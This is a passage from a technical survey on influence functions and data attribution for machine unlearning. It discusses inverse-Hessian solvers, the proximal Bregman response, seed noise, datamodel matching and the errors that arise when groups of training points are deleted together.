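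### Solvers that stop short

LiSSA, the sampling method that Koh and Liang used, computes the inverse as a geometric series. For a number $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1c=1+(1-c)+(1-c)^2+\dots$$

LiSSA applies the same idea to the damped Hessian, with a fresh random batch of training points for each term and a scaling factor $\eta$ that keeps the series from diverging. In a direction of curvature $c$, with damping $\lambda$, the average result after $J$ terms is the fraction

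$$1-\big(1-\eta(c+\lambda)\big)^J$$

of the correct answer. With $\eta=0.01$ and no damping, 1,000 terms are more than enough in a direction of curvature 1, but they recover only 1% of the movement in a direction of curvature 0.001. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping early acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\eta J)$, which is 0.1 in this example. When they restricted the estimates to directions of high curvature, the datamodeling score dropped substantially. The flat directions, which the solver reaches last, are therefore important for accuracy.

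Klochkov and Liu show how to set LiSSA's scaling factor, batch size and number of steps from two properties of the Gauss–Newton matrix: its largest curvature in any direction and its total curvature over all directions. They prove that even with a suitable scaling factor, LiSSA may fail to converge if the batches are too small, because the curvature of a small batch can differ too much from the average. Their rule gives at least 100 images per batch and 150 steps for ResNet-18, and 200 tokens per batch and 2,000 steps for Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter language model. When they ran ResNet-18 with batches of ten, the estimates converged more slowly, even when they averaged ten runs to use the same amount of data.

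These step counts are feasible partly because the recommendations assume damping of 5. With that much damping, flat directions, whose curvature is far below 5, all get almost the same multiplier, about 1/5.

Conjugate gradient needs positive curvature in every direction. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, the solver repeatedly met negative curvature in the raw Hessian and stopped early, which made the influence estimates unstable. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the solver's error still did not fall reliably, even with heavy damping. A third matrix, built from products of individual gradients, gave stable solutions. But outside the directions of those gradients, its damped inverse did little more than rescale its input, so the estimates were stable largely because they did not account for the curvature.

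Comparisons between solvers can mislead if the damping differs. Koh and Liang reported more accurate results from LiSSA than from conjugate gradient. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the difference to the software, which used different damping for the two solvers.

### How far the estimates miss

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on networks of increasing size. They deleted one training point at a time, retrained from a warm start, and compared the actual change in the loss on a chosen test point with the predicted change. They preferred to measure agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the training points have the same order by actual and predicted change, and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

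The smallest networks classified flowers from Iris, a dataset of 150 examples, so the researchers could compute the exact Hessian. A network with one hidden layer of five units reached a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a network eight layers deep also did considerably worse than shallow ones. The loss curved more sharply in the deeper networks, and the researchers suggest that this made the straight-line extrapolation less accurate. Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA reduced accuracy only slightly further, so the solver was not the main source of error in these small models.

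For larger networks, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on each test image. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
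|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the estimates for the highest-loss image get steadily worse as the networks get deeper. The pattern on CIFAR-10 is less regular, and weight decay does not always help, since VGG13 and ResNet-18 scored higher without it. In a separate experiment with the small CNN, which has only 2,600 parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images and was much lower for training points further down the influence ranking than for those at the top.

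On ImageNet, the correlations for both test images were below 0.15. But the retrained models varied widely, so part of that disagreement may be noise in the retraining results used as ground truth.

### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues divided the difference between a cold-start retrained model and an influence estimate into five parts. They started with cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the calculation that influence software performs.

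| Part | Change made at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained model |
| Proximity gap | Damping penalises distance from the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | A term that preserves the trained model's predictions replaces the training loss |
| Linearization error | Local approximations replace the network and the loss |
| Solver error | LiSSA or conjugate gradient replaces an exact solution |

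They deleted 20 random training points, one at a time, from models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. For logistic regression, every part was small. For neural networks, the first three parts dominated, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most cases. An influence estimate is therefore usually close to the result of the first three changes, which they named the *proximal Bregman response function*. If $\theta_s$ denotes the trained parameters, the response to deleting $z$ is the $\theta$ that minimises

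$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta_s)-\frac1N\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training point $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared distance between the two outputs. For classification, minimising it is equivalent to training on the trained model's predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The first term therefore keeps the predictions close to the trained model's, the second raises the loss on the deleted point, and the third is the damping. The trained model minimises the first and third terms even if its training never finished, so the result no longer includes the effect of extra training.

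For a small fully connected network on MNIST, influence estimates had a linear correlation of −0.55 with cold-start retraining, 0.22 with warm-start retraining and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. For ResNet-20, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate the correlations with retraining precisely, but the correlation with the proximal Bregman response was above 0.8 in all five networks that Bae and colleagues compared this way. They conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, but approximate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining, which is what people usually want to know.

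The answer to that different question can be wrong for unlearning. In the fully trained regression without damping, deleting the far point gives a response of exactly 1, which is the retrained slope. With damping of 4, the response is 1.4. If training stopped at a slope of 1.7, the undamped response is 0.5, because the calculation treats 1.7 as the correct slope for the full dataset and moves too far down from it. In the two-group model without weight decay, any positive damping leaves $b$ at 1, so even a perfect calculation of the response would remove nothing.

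Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which does not require an accurate copy of the retrained model. Unlearning does require one, so the first three gaps count as errors there. More damping lowered the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Damping can therefore bring an estimate closer to the proximal Bregman response while moving that response further from the retrained model.

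Tests that delete random points may also understate the linearization error for the most influential points, since most points have little influence. Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA with the proximal Bregman response for 25 ImageNet training images and 500 test images. The two agreed for some training images and were both close to zero for others. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, possibly because the model had moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

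### The dispute over the measurements

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the testing procedure may cause much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation. The largest curvature rose with network size, as Basu and colleagues had reported, but the estimates did not become less accurate as it rose.

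They also object to rank correlation as a measure. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the estimates followed the actual changes up to a constant factor in one and differed greatly from them in the other. Their third objection is to warm-start retraining, during which the test loss changed smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST. This suggests that the MNIST model had left the minimum where the estimate applied. Basu and colleagues had found that warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large datasets. They add that a first-order estimate may be too coarse for single deletions from large datasets. Deleting an Iris example changes its weight by about 0.0067, compared with 0.000017 for one of MNIST's 60,000 training digits.

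The reply by Epifano and colleagues weakens the evidence that depth makes influence estimates less accurate, but does less to show that they stay accurate in deeper networks. The reply computed influence only for the last layer and, on Iris, retrained only that layer. Freezing the layers below makes the loss convex, so this test avoids much of what makes deep networks difficult. On the larger image datasets, Epifano and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

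Hong and colleagues provide stronger evidence on depth because they retrained about 5,000 small networks for each setting on a dataset of 8-by-8-pixel digits. They removed random halves of the data and averaged over 50 random seeds. Deeper networks had lower datamodeling scores for every method, including the exact Hessian, while width mattered less. But Bae and colleagues had found no strong relationship between depth and any of their five parts.

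The same experiments show that more accurate curvature generally gives better influence estimates. The exact Hessian scored best or roughly tied for best, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix, and then by approximations that treat each layer separately and factorise its curvature into smaller matrices. How much each simplification lowered the score depended on how long the network had been trained. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the drop in score between the exact Hessian and the crudest approximation. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for only 5%, and the methods' scores were closer together. These networks were tiny, and the researchers caution that the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

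*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC, one of the factorised approximations, and concludes that EK-FAC is significantly more accurate than LiSSA on large models. But the bound assumes that the approximation gets the directions of curvature right and errs only in their strengths. Hong and colleagues found errors in the directions too, and larger ones in deeper networks.

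More accurate solutions also help in larger networks. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues started with EK-FAC and refined it with a few hundred LiSSA-like steps. Their influence functions reached datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings, including a fine-tuned GPT-2. For a convolutional image network, the score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 after refinement and averaging over several trained models.

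A datamodeling score of 0.5 against retrained models can be consistent with the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found. The score is computed by removing half of the data at once and averaging the outcomes over random seeds, so the true effect is larger and the noise smaller than in a test that deletes one point. It is also a rank correlation, which would not change if every estimate were twice as large. That is fine for finding influential examples, but the size of the update matters in unlearning, because a step half as long as it should be leaves roughly half of the point's effect in the model.

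Researchers still disagree about what an influence function should approximate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) interprets its damped Gauss–Newton estimates as the influence on the proximal Bregman response, while *Under the Influence* (2026) derives influence functions as an approximation to retraining from scratch. Cui develops a theory of influence only for convex models and defers the more brittle leave-one-out effects in neural networks to future work.

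## Do the estimates survive a change of random seed?

An influence estimate can change between two training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. One reason is that the estimator is noisy. LiSSA, for example, draws random batches, so its estimates vary slightly even for one fixed model. The estimate can also change because the two trained models differ. A point may then matter more in one model than in the other, and both estimates may be right. More computation reduces the noise in the estimator but not the differences between the models.

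A tiny change in training can alter the estimates a lot. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on MNIST digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Standard estimators gave one of these images a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

### When one point disappears in the noise

The leave-one-out effect has the same problem, because retraining without a point also means drawing a new seed. Suppose a model's output on a test image varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and deleting a training point shifts the average output by $\delta$. If we train $n$ models with the point and $n$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the shift to be twice the standard error, we need

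$$n=8\,(\sigma/\delta)^2.$$

Detecting a training point's effect requires eight models trained with the point and eight without it if the effect equals the standard deviation across seeds, and 800 of each if the effect is a tenth of that size.

In image datasets, most points have a far smaller effect than that. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained a ResNet-9 on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. For the median test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. If the effects of the $N=50{,}000$ training images add up, choosing half of them at random produces a variance of about $N\delta^2/4$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square effect of one image. $\delta$ is then about 0.5% of the standard deviation between seeds, and measuring an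 effect of that size would take about 340,000 models trained with the image and as many without it.

Highly influential points are the exception. Training on a CIFAR-100 image with a memorization score near 1 changes the model's prediction for that image in almost every run, so a handful of models is enough to see the effect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that influence does not depend on the seed for some pairs of training and test examples, but that such pairs are rare. It recommends trusting influence estimates only for these pairs. That advice is hard to follow in unlearning, because the operator must delete whichever points people ask to remove.

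The noise may also explain some of the poor results in earlier leave-one-out tests. *Under the Influence* lists sensitivity to randomness in retraining as one objection to using the leave-one-out effect as a target. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that the effect is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, deleted single examples and compared predicted with actual outputs. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. However, the dataset was small, and their predictions came from a related method that takes more computation than influence functions. Noise also cannot explain every failure, since the influence function fails in the two-group model without weight decay, which has no randomness.

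### Predicting a distribution of models

The disagreement over what influence functions approximate is partly about the target, the quantity to be estimated. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from its approximation as a major lesson of recent work, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) also distinguishes approximation error from a mismatch between the quantities that researchers compare. Bae and colleagues keep a single trained model and use the proximal Bregman response as the target instead of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep retraining as the target, but ask how deleting data changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

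Write $\mu_D$ for the distribution of trained parameters over all seeds when the training data are $D$, and $m$ for some measurement of a model, such as its loss on a test point. The *distributional influence* of a training point $z$ is

$$\Delta\big(m_\#\mu_D\,\|\,m_\#\mu_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $m_\#\mu_D$ is the distribution of the measurement and $\Delta$ is a chosen way of comparing two distributions. It can be the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

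Which training points rank as most influential depends on the measure chosen. In a regression with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more across seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained small networks without each of 20 random tenths of the data and ranked these subsets by their effect. The top two subsets by change in mean overlapped by about half with the top two by Wasserstein distance. Their overlap with the top two by change in variance was only 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

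Retraining without the forget set also produces a distribution of models, so an unlearning method can match their average output and still leave a trace if its own outputs vary too much or too little. In these experiments, influence functions predicted changes in variance poorly.

### Influence functions without convexity

The usual derivation of the influence function requires a loss with a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the training process instead. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ along the negative gradient of a random batch. Suppose we reduce the weight of the point $z$ throughout training, from full weight to none. Let $r_t$ be the first-order prediction of how much this changes the parameters after $t$ steps. Differentiating the training update gives

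$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta H_t r_t+\eta g_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $g_t$ is the contribution of $z$ to the batch gradient, which is zero if $z$ is not in the batch. Computing $r_t$ in this way is called *unrolled differentiation*.

The term $\eta g_t$ adds to the change each time $z$ appears, while $\eta H_t r_t$ pulls the parameters back towards values that suit the rest of the data. Averaged over batches, $g_t$ is $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)/N$ and $H_t$ is the full Hessian $H$. Once training has settled at a minimum, the two terms balance when $Hr=\nabla\ell(z,\theta)/N$, and so

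$$r=\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta),$$

which is the influence function's estimate for a deletion. The loss can have many minima, because each run gets an estimate for the minimum that it reached. To approximate the distribution of retrained models, one can therefore train several models on the full data and shift each by its own influence estimate.

The proof replaces convexity with weaker assumptions: the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, training converges fast enough to a local minimum, and the gradient of $z$ has no component along directions in which the loss is perfectly flat. Nothing shrinks $r_t$ along those directions, so it keeps a component that depends on the training history and that the influence function omits. On the concrete data, this component had almost no effect on the outputs, and the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached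 about 90% late in training.

A second proof assumes that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. When almost all the probability lies at the lowest loss, shifting every model by its influence estimate is the best small shift towards the distribution for the reweighted data.

Neither proof shows that the effect of slightly reducing a point's weight predicts the effect of deleting it. In the two-group model, the second group's point pulls $b$ to 1 if it has any weight, and $b$ stays at 0 only if the weight is zero. After long training, $r$ is therefore 0, while the true change from deleting the point is −1.

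### Influence as a statistical test

Panda and colleagues also compare distributions, but they define influence by how easily a statistical test can detect a deletion. The test uses a measurement of the model, such as its loss on a test example, to decide whether training used the full dataset or left out a subset $S$. If changing the seed affects the measurement more than deleting $S$ does, the test will often be wrong, and $S$ has little influence.

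An average effect cannot replace this comparison. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of the runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains once should delete the first example, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best should delete the second.

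A test has a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, and lowering one raises the other. To reduce this trade-off to one number, Panda and colleagues compare it with the task of distinguishing two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are $\mu$ apart:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test detects a deletion with $\mu=1$ about 26% of the time, and one with $\mu=3$ about 91% of the time. They prove that the trade-off approaches this form when training consists of many similar small steps, much as sums of many random variables approach a bell curve.

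Measuring $\mu$ directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times, so their algorithm, f-INE, collects its samples at checkpoints of one run. At each checkpoint it measures how well the gradient of a random batch aligns with the gradient of the test example, once with $S$ added to the batch and once without. To reduce the correlation between checkpoints, it subtracts the same kind of measurement taken on an auxiliary model trained alongside. It then tries every threshold for separating the two sets of samples and reports the $\mu$ of largest magnitude.

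They tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with 50 examples biased against Joe Biden and 50 biased against abortion. They compared it with LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. For each training example, they divided the standard deviation of its score across three seeds by the size of its mean score. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking also contained more than 60% of the examples biased against Biden, compared with 44% for LESS.

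Stable scores can still be inaccurate predictions of retraining. A method that gave every example the same fixed score would be perfectly stable. Because f-INE keeps the largest $\mu$ over all thresholds, its scores may also stay further from zero, which by itself lowers a ratio with the mean in the denominator. Both sets of samples come from models that trained on $S$ throughout, so the algorithm never uses a model trained without $S$.

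### Noise in the standard score

Seed variance also affects the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across models retrained on random subsets of the data. The exact definition takes the actual output for a test example $q$ and a subset $S$ to be $F_q(S)$, the average output over all possible seeds.

Nobody can train with all possible seeds, so researchers average over a few, often five. Vary and colleagues show what the remaining noise does. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance of $F_q$ across subsets, then with $R$ seeds per subset the expected linear correlation is

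$$\text{observed correlation}\approx\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Adding more subsets does not remove this bias. The table applies the formula to a perfect method, using the median $\lambda$ that Vary and colleagues measured in three settings. The formula is for linear correlation, but in their tests rank correlations differed from linear ones by at most about 0.02.

| Setting | $\lambda$ | Highest score, 1 seed | Highest score, 5 seeds | Highest score, 20 seeds |
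|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, question-answering data | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds could therefore correspond to a true correlation of about 0.65. Results for the two language models may be less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters.

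Vary and colleagues propose estimating the seed variance from as few as two seeds per subset and subtracting it. This reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrained models. They also correct a separate bias from computing rank correlations on few subsets. With this correction, 32 subsets matched the accuracy of 96 on CIFAR-10. Even a corrected score measures only changes in the average output, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, so it cannot be used to check whether an estimate gets the spread between seeds right.

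### Averaging over models and over groups

If seeds add random error to influence estimates, averaging the estimates over several trained models should reduce it. TRAK, a popular variant of the influence function, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and combines the results from several models. Vary and colleagues find that the gain follows the same kind of formula as before, with the number of models $E$ in place of $R$ and the estimator's own noise ratio $c$ in place of $\lambda$. With $c=4$, one model reaches 45% of the best possible correlation and ten models reach 85%. In most cases, they could use this formula and the results from two models to predict the scores of larger ensembles to within 0.008, but single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 was so noisy that they needed five.

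Averaging does not correct errors that every model shares. If the damping makes every estimate half as large as it should be, the average will also be half as large as it should be.

Influence scores can also be averaged over groups of similar training examples. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks and recorded which mechanisms had generated each task, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. Across seeds and other variations in training, the rank correlation between influence scores was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 when the scores were averaged over all tasks that shared a mechanism. For TRAK, averaging raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.84. The paper's introduction reports 0.82 and 0.86 for a similar comparison, so the gain is modest either way. An operator can use group averages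 to learn which kinds of data matter, but deletion requests are for particular examples.

### Datamodel matching

*Datamodels* average over many retrained models instead of many influence estimates. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores by averaging over models trained on random subsets, and a datamodel uses such models to predict the output for any subset. For a given image $x$, it is a linear function

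$$\hat f_x(S)=\beta_0(x)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x),$$

where $\beta_i(x)$ is the effect of including training point $i$. Researchers fit the coefficients by regression on the outputs of the retrained models, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use datamodels to solve a problem that they call missing targets. Gradient ascent should stop for each forget point at the loss that the point would have in a retrained model, but nobody knows that value. When they ran SCRUB, a well-known method that combines ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, different images reached the right level at different times and then overshot it. Their alternative, *datamodel matching*, predicts a target for each image:

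1. Before any deletion request, train many models on random halves of the data and fit datamodels to their outputs.
2. When a request arrives, take the forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
3. For each of these images, subtract the forget set's coefficients from the current model's output, which gives the target $h(x)=f_x(\hat\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$.
4. Fine-tune the current model for a few passes to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the targets.

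If the model gives an image's correct class a score of 9 and the forget set's coefficients for that score add up to 4, the target is 5. Fine-tuning stops changing the score once it reaches 5, so training too long does little harm.

The fine-tuning has to include forget points because the retain set leaves many directions in parameter space unconstrained. Georgiev and colleagues examined a linear regression with 400 parameters and 100 training points, and deleted five of the points. Less than 0.01% of the required parameter change lay in the span of the retain set's inputs. Matching the correct outputs on the retain set alone made almost no progress, while matching them on all 100 points converged quickly.

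They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet. The forget sets were random images or groups of similar ones, such as dogs facing the same way. For each image, they compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models, so the test covered the whole distribution of outputs across seeds. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining and clearly outperformed gradient ascent, SCRUB and further training on the retain set, which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on the true outputs of retrained models took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to match the result on the forget set.

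The targets shift every model's output by the same amount, whatever its seed, so they preserve the spread between seeds and cannot reproduce the effect of a deletion that changes it. The close match suggests that the spread changed little for these forget sets. The largest remaining errors were on some retained images, possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

The 5% excludes the computation needed to fit the datamodels. The main experiments used 20,000 models trained on half the data, which takes roughly as much computation as 10,000 full trainings. Datamodel matching would therefore use less computation than retraining only after about 10,500 separate requests. Georgiev and colleagues report that 1,000 models are enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the number of requests to about 530. But they tested only single requests, and they warn that after many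 updates the model may drift too far for the stored coefficients to remain accurate. Replacing the datamodels with TRAK estimates from 300 checkpoints reduced the computation for estimation about a thousandfold. The results were worse than with datamodels but better than those of the earlier methods. All these experiments used classifiers with few classes, and fitting a separate datamodel for every class, or for every word in a language model's vocabulary, would take far more computation.

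Georgiev and colleagues also tried a target that needs less computation because it uses only each forget point's effect on itself, which is essentially its memorization score. This worked as well as the full datamodel for random forget sets but was clearly worse for groups of similar images. Rescaling the scores did not help, because similar images also support one another's predictions.

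## What goes wrong when many points are removed together?

A deletion request can cover many points, such as every photograph a person uploaded. The estimate that is fastest to compute for a set is the sum of its members' influences, but effects do not add up this way even when each one is known exactly. Suppose we delete the far point (4, 8) and one ordinary point (1, 1) from the five-point regression. Three points at (1, 1) remain, so the slope falls from 1.8 to 1, a change of −0.8. The influence estimates add up to −0.16 + 0.04 = −0.12, and the true leave-one-out effects add up to −0.8 + 0.042, or about −0.76. The second sum is much closer but still wrong, because the ordinary point affects the slope only while the far point is pulling the line away from it. Once the far point is gone, the line passes through all the ordinary points, and deleting one of them does not change the slope.

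For regression with one input, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the exact effect of deleting a set $F$ as a ratio:

$$\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-F}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}x_ie_i}{\sum_{i\in R}x_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the residual and $R$ is the retain set. In the example this is (3.2 − 0.8)/3 = 0.8. The ratio is the Newton step with the retain set's curvature. Its numerator is a sum over the deleted points, but every deletion also shrinks the denominator, which enlarges the effect of all the others.

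### Points that cover for one another

The shrinking denominator matters most when the deleted points resemble each other. In the regression with two copies of the far point, deleting one copy moves the slope by only 0.089, but deleting both moves it by 0.889. Hu and colleagues call this amplification and prove that deleting all $c$ copies of a point with leverage $h$ has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

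times the effect of deleting one. Here the ratio is 10, and it grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, when the copies supply nearly all the data in their direction.

Summing individual influences can badly underestimate the effect of removing a small group from a large dataset. In the two-group model, let the second group have ten points with the value 1, and let weight decay add a curvature of 0.1 along $b$. Training gives $b=0.990$. If one point is removed, the other nine keep $b$ close to 1, so each point's influence is tiny. Summing the ten influences moves $b$ only to 0.980, while retraining without the group would give $b=0$.

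| Deleted points | True change | Summed influence | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary points | +0.089 | +0.080 | +0.084 | +0.089 |
| Far point and one ordinary point | −0.8 | −0.12 | −0.76 | −0.8 |
| Both copies of the far point | −0.889 | −0.099 | −0.178 | −0.889 |
| Group of ten, change in $b$ | −0.990 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.990 |

Correcting each point for its own leverage rescues the second row but hardly helps in the last two. The general formula for least squares, which Hu and colleagues derive, explains the difference. Let $X_F$ hold the deleted inputs, and let $M=X_F(X^\top X)^{-1}X_F^\top$. The diagonal of $M$ contains the deleted points' leverages, and the other entries, called *cross-leverages*, measure how much each pair overlaps. Then

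$$\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-F}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X_F^\top(I-M)^{-1}e_F.$$

Replacing $(I-M)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix gives the summed influence. Keeping only the diagonal of $M$ gives the sum of leave-one-out effects, which is exact if all cross-leverages are zero. For two copies of the same point, the cross-leverage equals the leverage of each copy.

Cross-leverages can also make a group's effect smaller than that of one of its members. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation and construct regressions in which removing the two points with the largest individual effects changes a prediction less than removing only one of them.

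### Group effects on real data

Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained logistic regression on five datasets, including handwritten digits, spam emails and hospital records, and tried to make the influence estimates fail. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Some groups were random. In others, the points shared a feature value, formed a cluster or strongly influenced the same test point. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

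The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but they were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A Newton step, which accounts for the change in curvature, predicted the actual effects closely on most of the datasets, so most of the error came from ignoring that change. The ranking was also fairly accurate for natural groups. In a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation for deleting all of one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86.

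The errors have the same sign because deletion can only reduce the curvature of a convex loss. For a single point in least squares, the estimated effect of removal is too small, whatever the direction of that effect. These underestimates partly cancel in a random group, where the points' effects differ in direction, but add up when the effects are all in the same direction.

None of this guarantees a good ranking. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. Even when each group consisted of copies of a single point, they could make the correlation disappear by varying how much data remained in each point's direction. They left open why real datasets behave so much better. The underestimation matters for unlearning even when the ranking is right.

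### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose adding up Newton steps for single points instead of influence functions:

$$\hat\theta_{-F}\approx\hat\theta+\sum_{i\in F}H_{-i}^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $H_{-i}$ is the Hessian of the summed loss without point $i$. In least squares this is the sum of leave-one-out effects in the table. For logistic regression, one computes each term by dividing the point's ordinary influence by $1-h_i$, where the leverage $h_i$ now includes a factor $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ for how uncertain the model's prediction $\hat y_i$ is. The estimate therefore needs only one inverse Hessian, and one can still compute each point's contribution once and reuse it for any forget set.

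They tested the method on five two-class problems with images, emails and sounds. The inputs were features from frozen networks in four of the problems and word counts in the fifth. They deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, at random or in clusters, and retrained a logistic regression each time. The rescaled estimates were close to the true changes in almost every case, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. The gap widened when they reduced the number of training points relative to the number of features, or weakened the penalty on large parameters. Both changes increase a single point's share of the curvature.

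These results also suggest an answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most points have similar leverage, the ordinary estimates are all too small by about the same factor, so their ranking is still correct. In a dataset of cats and dogs, most points did not have similar leverage. The relationship between the estimated and actual effects depended on how the deleted images were chosen, so the ordinary estimates got even the ranking wrong, but the rescaled estimates stayed accurate.

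Rescaling still ignores cross-leverage, so it would fail on the group of ten in the table. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the difference between rescaling and a full Newton step by a term that grows with the square of the number of deleted points and with the overlap between them. For random Gaussian inputs, they expect the relative difference to be small when the number of deleted points is well below $N/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 9,600 images and 2,048 features, as in two of their datasets, that limit would be roughly 210 images, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method was less accurate on the sounds and on the smallest subsamples of a set of film reviews, and they tested it only on logistic regression.

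Random deletions cause a further error, because removing a random tenth of the data shrinks the curvature by about a tenth in every direction, and no single point's leverage reflects that. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, therefore multiply the rescaled sum by $N/(N-k)$, where $k$ is the number of deleted points. On 65,536 synthetic points and on film reviews, this doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were both substantially more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for large random deletions. The extra factor assumes that the deleted points supply an average share of the curvature. When the deleted points are the far point and one ordinary point, the factor changes the estimate from −0.76 to −1.26, which is further from the true value of −0.8.

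### Searching for the worst set

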